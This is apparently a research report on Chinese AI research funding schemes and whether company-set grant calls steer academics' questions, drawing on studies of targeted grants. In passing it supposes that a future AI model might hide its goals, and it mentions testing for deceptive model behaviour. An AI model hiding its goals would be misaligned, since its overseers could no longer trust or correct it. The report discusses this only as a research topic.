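Shanghai's government and the Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly offered a more manageable grant in 2025. The city's science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会) set out the terms in *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025). Each technical project received 500,000 yuan for one year, and the best project in each research direction could get another 1 million yuan for a second phase.

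Two of the nine technical directions were relevant to safety, and the commission planned up to two projects for each. One covered recognising AI-made content, even when someone tries to disguise it, and tracing it to the model that produced it. The other covered designing language models whose statements people can trace to a source. The first is very similar to Tencent's 2025 topic on AI-made media, so an academic interested in that subject could seek either state or company funding.

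Another direction was for models that keep improving themselves through feedback from their environment. The commission asked only for work on this self-improvement, not on how to supervise such a model, which safety researchers might worry about.

Applicants had to work for an organisation registered in Shanghai. After the review, the laboratory negotiated the required results and tests with each winner, and winners who could not reach an agreement lost the grant. This gave the laboratory a lot of influence over the final projects, even though it is not a company.

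### The NSFC's joint funds with companies

In the NSFC's joint fund with companies, applicants choose from a list of research directions, as they do in a company fund. The second batch for 2026 lists 63, and the NSFC normally funds at most one project for each. The companies are China National Petroleum, China Communications Construction and the power company Huaneng, so most of the directions concern drilling, bridges, tunnels and power stations.

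One direction, from Huaneng, is mainly about the safety of large models. The project would detect abnormal data, defend models in the power system against attacks, trace attacks that spread between models in different regions, and measure and reduce the risk of hallucinations. These problems are serious because a mistake in a power system could cut off electricity to many people. But the project is designed around Huaneng's needs, so an academic who wants to study deception in language models would need other funding.

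Applicants need a senior title here too. The NSFC encourages them to work with the companies' own research units, which could help them get realistic data.

### Beijing's fund with Xiaomi

Beijing has a similar arrangement with Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars. In 2024 their joint fund had ten key topics for teams and 19 smaller "frontier" topics. The city's natural science foundation (北京市自然科学基金) sets out the conditions in its guide, *2024年度市基金-小米联合基金项目申请须知* (2024).

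Junior academics at eligible institutions could apply for a frontier project, since a doctorate was enough to qualify. They could design their own project within the listed topics. The foundation does not support people who send essentially the same proposal to several funders, so an academic could not reuse a rejected Rhino-Bird application while it was under review elsewhere.

Two of the 2024 topics were about understanding language models. One was a key project in which researchers would study how a model stores knowledge, then find, change or delete specific facts. They had to correct at least 75% of hallucinations, and the stated aim was accuracy, as in Tencent's film-script topic. The other was a frontier topic on interpretability, in which academics would compare language models with recordings from inside the human brain to see whether models and brains process speech in similar ways.

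Beijing's 2026 guide lists 19 Xiaomi topics in information technology, and none has AI safety in its title. The funds that the city runs with its districts include more relevant topics. One covers attacks and defences for robots and other AI systems with bodies, and another covers safety testing for humanoid robots. A third covers risks when language models in the power industry use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools. An academic in Beijing who works on AI agents might find these joint funds a better fit than Xiaomi's.

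### Shanghai's Explorer program

Shanghai has gone further than Beijing in giving companies a formal role. Its Explorer program, which began in 2021, pays for basic research with money from the city and from companies or other organisations. Shanghai's science and technology commission describes companies as the people who set the exam questions and mark the answers. The process has four main steps:

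1. A company proposes topics based on its own needs and those of its industry.
2. The commission consults experts and publishes the call.
3. The commission organises the review of proposals and approves the winners.
4. Companies and users take the leading role in judging the finished work.

A co-funding company must normally contribute at least 3 million yuan a year. It appoints someone to follow each project, and it can propose making major changes or ending the project early. If a researcher needs to change the content of the work, the company has to agree and the commission has to approve. An academic who found a more important safety problem halfway through would therefore need the company's permission to pursue it.

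The rules also bar companies from tailoring a topic to an applicant they have already chosen, and neither the companies nor their affiliates may carry out the projects they fund. This should prevent the most obvious abuse, a company using public money to pay for its own research. Companies can still get to know applicants early, because applicants are told in the May 2026 call to ask the co-funder about its needs before they apply.

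That call has 57 topics in six areas, including synthetic biology, medical equipment and manufacturing. None is about AI safety in the narrow sense. The closest is a model that classifies cervical cancer from scans and can show doctors which features it relied on. 上海市科学技术委员会's *2025年度基础研究计划“探索者计划”（第二批）拟立项项目* (2025), the city's list of proposed winners for the 2025 round, includes two projects on running large models efficiently on Chinese AI chips.

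The program's research topics could change with its sponsors. When the commission advertised for new co-funders in September 2025, AI was one of its three preferred industries, and it asked for a commitment of at least three years. An AI company could use the program to fund safety research, but would have to propose the topic.

Other places have adopted the idea. Jiangsu's 2026 basic research plan includes projects that the province and companies jointly fund, and it uses the same comparison to setting and marking an exam.

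### Foreign grants

It is unclear whether foreign charitable grants for AI safety reach mainland universities, or which rules a university would have to follow to accept one. Many questions that Chinese companies leave out would fit Open Philanthropy's 2025 research areas, so its grants could be an important source of money if academics can use them. Such a grant probably would not count as vertical funding. Academics who are interested should ask their university's research office before writing a proposal.

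### How the sizes compare

Most of these special and mixed grants pay much more per year than a main Rhino-Bird grant. Each annual figure below is the grant's total divided by the length of the project.

| Grant | Total (yuan) | Length | Per year (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhino-Bird, 2023 | 150,000–200,000 | 1 year | 150,000–200,000 |
| NSFC generative AI, 2024 | 500,000 | 1 year | 500,000 |
| NSFC explainable AI, cultivation, 2025 | 400,000 | 3 years | 133,000 |
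| NSFC explainable AI, key, 2025 | 3 million | 4 years | 750,000 |
| NSFC explainable AI, key, 2026 | 2 million | 3 years | 667,000 |
| NSFC with companies, key, 2026 | 2.6 million | 4 years | 650,000 |
| Shanghai large models, first phase, 2025 | 500,000 | 1 year | 500,000 |
| Beijing–Xiaomi, cultivation, 2026 | 500,000 | 2–3 years | 167,000–250,000 |
| Beijing–Xiaomi, most key projects, 2026 | 3 million | 2–3 years | 1–1.5 million |
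| Shanghai Explorer, May 2026 | 800,000–2 million | 1–3 years | 267,000–1.8 million |

The NSFC's figures cover only the direct costs of research. Larger grants also have to support more people. In 2024 a key project with Xiaomi had to include two to four linked subprojects, which often means that several research groups will share the money. If the same rule applied in 2026, a grant of 3 million yuan over three years could give each of four groups 250,000 yuan a year, only slightly more than a Rhino-Bird grant.

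The extra time may matter more than the extra money. A cultivation grant in explainable AI paid less per year than a Rhino-Bird grant but lasted three times as long, so a researcher could spend the first year building a test for deceptive behaviour and still have two years to use it.

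## Do company-set calls change the questions academics study?

Company calls probably lead some academics to study different questions, but mostly ones close to their existing work. Nobody seems to have measured this for the Chinese funds. The closest evidence comes from targeted grants made by a government agency in the United States and a foundation in Sweden.

### Steering, selection and relabelling

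When a funded project closely matches a company's topic, there are three possible explanations. Suppose a lecturer wins a grant to build a language model that screens news articles for harmful content:

- **Steering:** she was studying how models deceive people, and changed her question because a company offered to pay for content screening.
- **Selection:** she had worked on content screening for years, and the reviewers chose her because of it.
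- **Relabelling:** she still studies deception, but her proposal presents it as a way to catch misleading news.

The explanations can overlap. An academic might move slightly towards a topic and exaggerate the move in the proposal.

If the funds mainly select academics who already study the questions companies list, closing them would leave those academics with similar questions and less money. If the funds mainly steer academics towards those questions, some would probably return to other subjects. Relabelling existing work to fit a call could even help AI safety, because it lets people do research that no company has listed.

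### Where a company could influence a project

The topic list reaches the most people because everyone who considers applying reads it, including the large majority who won't win. A lecturer with three half-formed ideas will probably develop the one that fits a topic, and Rhino-Bird's limit of one topic per applicant makes it harder to include the other two in the proposal.

Company experts who review proposals mainly select among questions that applicants have already written. Their review can still influence those questions indirectly if applicants guess what the company's staff will like and write their proposals to match.

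Access to data can have a stronger effect on what academics study. An academic who can study fraud on WeChat with Tencent's help, but can't get records of how Tencent's models fail, has a good reason to study fraud. Grantees who visited Tencent under the CCF's 2020 rules worked on technical problems that interested both them and the Tencent team.

Computing power is more neutral because the same chips can run almost any experiment. But *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes a "compute divide" between universities and companies, and an academic who lacks computing power might accept a company's question to get it.

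The midterm report discourages academics from changing their question halfway through, so it probably preserves any influence the call has already had. Follow-on money gives Tencent the most influence over an individual, but only a few grantees get that far.

### Anyi Rao's film-video project

The clearest match between a call and a project is in HKUST's announcement of Anyi Rao's 2025 Rhino-Bird grant. HKUST describes the project in six sentences, and each has a counterpart, in the same order, in the introduction to topic 4.8 on Tencent's 2025 list. That topic is about generating high-quality video for film and television.

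Both texts begin with the rapid progress of video generation and its commercial value. They then explain that film-makers have special requirements, which they divide into content and image quality. They give the same examples, such as the director's use of the camera, colour and the laws of physics. Both end with the aims of finding ways to judge generated video and giving people finer control over it. The main change is that Tencent's "this topic" has become "this project".

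This shows that someone reused Tencent's description to announce the grant, but not that Tencent changed Rao's research. The announcement is publicity, and a communications officer may have written it from the call without seeing the proposal. It also leaves out most of Tencent's five suggested research directions, such as adding frames to make fast movement smoother, so readers can't tell which ones Rao chose.

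Rao's earlier work suggests that Tencent's call selected a researcher already working on similar questions, rather than changing what he studied. He co-authored MovieNet, a 2020 dataset for teaching computers to understand films, and the 2023 paper on ControlNet, a method that gives people more control over image generators, so a topic on controllable film video was close to what he already did. Tencent may still have influenced the details, for example by getting him to spend more time on measuring quality.

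HKUST's account of a 2026 winner, Fangneng Zhan, is very different and explains his method in detail. He uses a model that can already interpret three-dimensional scenes and movement to train a video generator to keep objects consistent as the camera moves. He also plans a benchmark that will measure, among other things, what the generator adds in areas the camera hasn't shown before. Tencent's 2026 topic list doesn't seem to be public, so there is no way to check how much of this came from the call. But the contrast suggests that the wording of an announcement depends heavily on who wrote it.

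The history of another winner, Zhang Feng, is better evidence because it has dates. Zhang works on databases at Renmin University of China and won the Rhino-Bird Fund's top prize for 2021. According to Renmin University's *Award-winning Young Scientist Scales New Heights in Big Data Computing* (2023), he and his team had recognised the underlying problem by 2017. They proposed computing directly on compressed data and presented the idea at a conference in 2018. He joined the fund in 2021 because he saw it as a chance to put the results to use.

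The main idea was therefore at least three years older than the grant, which is strong evidence of selection. But Zhang also said the collaboration gave him "an industrial perspective" for his research. During the collaboration, he applied his method to social network graphs, where it can store a fact about shared friends once instead of many times. That would be useful to Tencent, which owns WeChat, and may be a small case of steering, though the university doesn't say who suggested using the method this way.

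Neither project is about AI safety, where selection might be weaker because fewer academics will already be working on a new problem such as identity checks for AI agents.

### How far scientists move for a grant

The best estimate of how much money it takes to change a scientist's research direction comes from American medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) compared applications to targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, with NIH applications on questions that scientists chose themselves.

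Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, first measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers. His software gave two texts a high score if they often used the same rare terms. He then estimated how similarity and money affected whether scientists applied, accounting for how many competitors they expected.

Scientists' similarity to a call mattered far more than the money offered. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The NIH would have to offer four times as much money to get a scientist to move by one standard deviation. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra money needed at $1 million a year.

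One standard deviation is a small change of topic that most people outside the field would hardly notice. In his online appendix, Myers gives the example of virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. A project one standard deviation less similar would be a monkey trial of a vaccine for the monkey equivalent of HIV.

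By this standard, a main Rhino-Bird grant is tiny, since even 200,000 yuan is less than $30,000. But the comparison probably exaggerates how hard it is to get a computer scientist to change topics. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas someone who switches between problems with language models can keep most of their tools. New lecturers may also have less invested in a subject than the average NIH applicant.

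A Swedish study suggests that calls can affect people who never get the money. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, examined 21 calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. The calls drew 1,234 applications, and 152 won. The researchers built a comparison group from scientists in Sweden who published in the same fields but didn't apply.

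They used software to compare the text of each call with the titles and abstracts of each scientist's papers, from five years before the call to five years after. They matched applicants with similar non-applicants and compared how much each group changed:

| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All applicants and non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants and non-applicants | 0.116 |
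| Winners and rejected applicants | −0.016 (not statistically significant) |

Applicants shifted their research towards the call's topic, but winning funding made no detectable difference to how far they shifted. Winners also didn't publish significantly more papers than rejected applicants, so extra papers on other subjects probably weren't masking an effect of the money.

Mancuso and Broström think applying for a grant can itself change what scientists study. To write a proposal, scientists have to develop new ideas and find collaborators, and those who are rejected can look for money elsewhere. If this is right, the large number of rejected applicants matters more than the small number of grants. The Rhino-Bird Fund had rejected more than 2,000 academics by 2025, if HKUST's total of 2,800 applicants is accurate.

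Another explanation is that scientists apply when they are already about to change topics. Matching people on their past papers can't fully rule this out, because plans don't appear in papers. Mancuso and Broström say in the journal version of *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026) that they have not definitively separated the effect of the call from selection.

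Relabelling may also explain the apparent shift. The software compared words, so a scientist who only rewrote the abstract would appear to have changed topic. This explanation is less convincing for rejected applicants, who have little reason to keep using a funder's language for five years, though some may have reused parts of their proposals.

The effect was small in any case, at an eighth of a standard deviation. That is much less than the difference between the two monkey vaccines, although the two studies measured similarity differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

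### What happens when companies pay

Company money doesn't always narrow research. The sociologist James Evans mapped more than 18,000 articles on *Arabidopsis*, a flowering plant that geneticists use as a model. *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010) reports that government-funded studies clustered around established themes, while industry-funded ones more often tried new techniques and unusual combinations of genes. Evans suggests this is because other scientists judge government grants and tend to reward work that fits existing theories, while companies care more about finding something useful.

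The same could happen with Chinese company funds. Tencent's topic on agent identity, for example, might attract cryptographers to a problem that a panel of professors would have overlooked. But Evans compared articles by who funded them, so the companies in that study may have chosen scientists who were already more adventurous.

Research on social media gives more reason for concern. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals and found that 49% had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, collaboration or employment.

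Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the articles into five subjects based on their references. Without any bias by topic, each subject should have had about the same share of company ties, and three of them did. But ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern would suit the companies, because it draws attention to users' choices and away from the design of the product. The researchers say they can't definitively show that funding caused it.

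Tencent's safety topics are similarly weighted towards threats from attackers outside the company. If academics followed the list closely, research on outside threats would grow faster than research on the models' own behaviour.

Company-set calls could change what a field studies even if no academic changed their question. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that companies can influence a field by supporting honest researchers whose work already suits them, because those researchers then publish more, win promotion and gain influence over what others study.

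That argument is plausible, but it depends on how much support each person gets. In the social media study, the 10% of authors with the most support accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. The Rhino-Bird Fund spreads its money more widely, since winners can't apply in the next round. One small grant with no further funding is unlikely to make someone dominant in a field.

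Studies of AI research as a whole show how much of it companies fund, but not what academics would have studied without that money. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022, so companies were far from the only influence. The researchers didn't compare scientists' topics before and after a grant.

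*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says there is already evidence that industry has affected the focus of AI safety research. But that claim covers industry's dominance in general, including its control of data and computing power, and open funds are a very small part of that. Safety researchers could easily be choosing questions in response to the companies' models rather than their grants.

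### What Chinese academics have written

No researcher seems to have surveyed or interviewed applicants to these funds about whether a call changed their research question. A few academics have written more generally about working with companies.

The chemist Zheng Nanfeng (2024), in *营造鼓励年轻学者解决真正科学问题的氛围*, describes how his research at Xiamen University changed. Until 2014 he liked to let his ideas roam freely. He then began working closely with industry, and his first practical successes came from using his knowledge of basic science to solve problems companies already had. This is one of the few first-hand accounts of something like companies steering research, and he is happy with the result. But he was an established scientist who had already won a major national grant, so he was in a position to turn a company down.

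Some academics want companies to have more influence. Guan Xiaohong (2025), in *学科交叉应用基础研究项目布局、凝练与实施的思考*, argues that many projects in applied basic research need companies to set the questions and evaluate the answers. Guan, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, praises a scheme in which Huawei turns problems from its industrial departments into more basic questions and publishes them worldwide. His main examples are chip design and energy, where a company can often tell quickly whether an answer works.

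Company-set calls are worse suited to research on a company's own faults, because a company that sets a question about its model's safety and then judges the answer has a conflict of interest.

Career incentives probably limit how far academics will go to please a company. Fu, in *The Transformation in the Dynamics of Scientific Stratification in the New Era*, used a survey of Chinese university researchers to study what affects their professional standing. The number of papers and the level of state grants had important effects on job titles, management posts and selection for talent programmes. The number of company and other horizontal projects had some effect on overall standing, but not on these three measures. A lecturer who wants promotion therefore has reason to keep studying a question that the state will fund. A company project that produces good papers can still help, so companies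 have most influence where their topics are also publishable.

### How convincing are the arguments against steering?

Even small, short grants may influence which questions academics study. A lecturer choosing between two projects of similar interest may need little persuasion, and a one-year grant can pay for the student, code and data that make the next project on the same topic easier. The Swedish results also suggest that a call can influence people it doesn't fund. For larger changes, Myers's results support the argument that the grants are too small and short to alter anyone's career.

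Tencent also lets applicants go beyond the suggested directions on its list. This gives them freedom over methods and details, but probably much less over the subject. Applicants don't know how reviewers will treat an unusual proposal, and even a normal one has only about a one-in-nine chance of winning, so it is sensible to stay close to the description. The freedom is most useful for presenting existing research as an extension of a listed topic.

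A third argument is that the state encourages the same changes, so companies deserve little of the credit or blame for them. HKUST describes the 2025 Rhino-Bird round as responding to national needs in science and technology, and Shanghai's science and technology commission wants companies to set questions for basic research that the city helps fund. An academic who took up AI for carbon storage in 2025 could have been following Tencent, the government or both.

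The overlap between company and state priorities makes steering by companies harder to detect, but not impossible. Some company topics, such as finding criminal gangs on WeChat, are too specific to come from national policy. The state has also asked for things that companies didn't, most clearly in the 2024 call on aligning large models with human values.

The best defence of the funds is that companies can steer academics towards more useful questions. In the English guide to the 2020 round, the CCF promised young academics "access to real industry problems and actual business needs". Companies know which attacks happen and what they cost. Without that knowledge, a lecturer might spend years defending a model against an attack that no criminal would use.

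Companies have less reason to list problems that don't yet cost them money. A company can count its losses from fraud, but it can't easily put a price on the chance that a future model will hide its goals. Company-set topics can therefore make research on present harms more realistic while drawing academics away from research on future harms.

### A test that could separate the explanations

The CCF and Tencent probably have most of the data needed for a good test: the names of all applicants, the topics they chose and the reviewers' rankings. They could share these with independent researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

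The researchers would compare winners, near-winners who ranked just below them, and similar academics who didn't apply. They would collect each person's papers from about five years before the call to three years after the award. Including people who didn't apply is essential because if the call changes what winners and near-winners study equally, as in Sweden, comparing only those two groups would hide the effect.

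For each group, the researchers would calculate the average change in similarity to the chosen topic. The effect of the call on near-winners would be:

(near-winners after − near-winners before) − (non-applicants after − non-applicants before)

To detect relabelling, they would measure the words and the work separately. Software could score titles and abstracts. Experts who didn't know the author, the date or the result of the application would read only the methods and experiments, and judge what question the paper could answer. The explanations predict different results:

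| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Selection | Winners were already closer to the topic before the call, and move no more than the other groups |
| Relabelling | Abstracts move towards the topic, but experiments don't |
| Steering by the money | Winners' experiments move more than near-winners' |
| Steering by the call | Winners' and near-winners' experiments both move more than those of non-applicants |

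The last result would still have a weakness, because applicants may already have been planning to change subject. A company could solve this by writing more topics than it needs and choosing at random which ones to publish that year. Researchers would then compare academics who work near the published topics with those who work near the unpublished ones, whether or not they applied. Any consistent difference would very likely come from the call. The company would lose little, since it could publish the remaining topics a year later.

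Outsiders could do part of the test now, because the 2025 topic list and many of the winners' earlier papers are public. They could check, as with Rao, how close the winners' work was to their topics before May 2025. That would show how far the fund selected people already working on its topics, but not what the winners would have done without it.

A study of this question would do better to start from lists of winners than from acknowledgements in papers. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor showed up in published acknowledgements and public lists of awards. A study that relied on acknowledgements could mistake many funded academics for unfunded ones.

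The small number of grants is a bigger problem. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 1,100 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the Swedish one. Measuring the same people before and after the call would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. But at 26 winners a year, the Rhino-Bird Fund would have had only about 360 winners in its first 14 rounds. Tencent's separate FinTech programme could add more people, since it rejected more than 500 applicants in 2025 alone, judging by Shenzhen University's figures.

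Even pooling the funds might not give a large enough sample for safety research. Tencent's 2025 list had seven safety topics, which probably means about seven winners. Interviews would be more useful for a group that small. Researchers could ask each winner, and as many rejected applicants as possible, to show the last proposal they wrote before reading the call and explain what they changed afterward.
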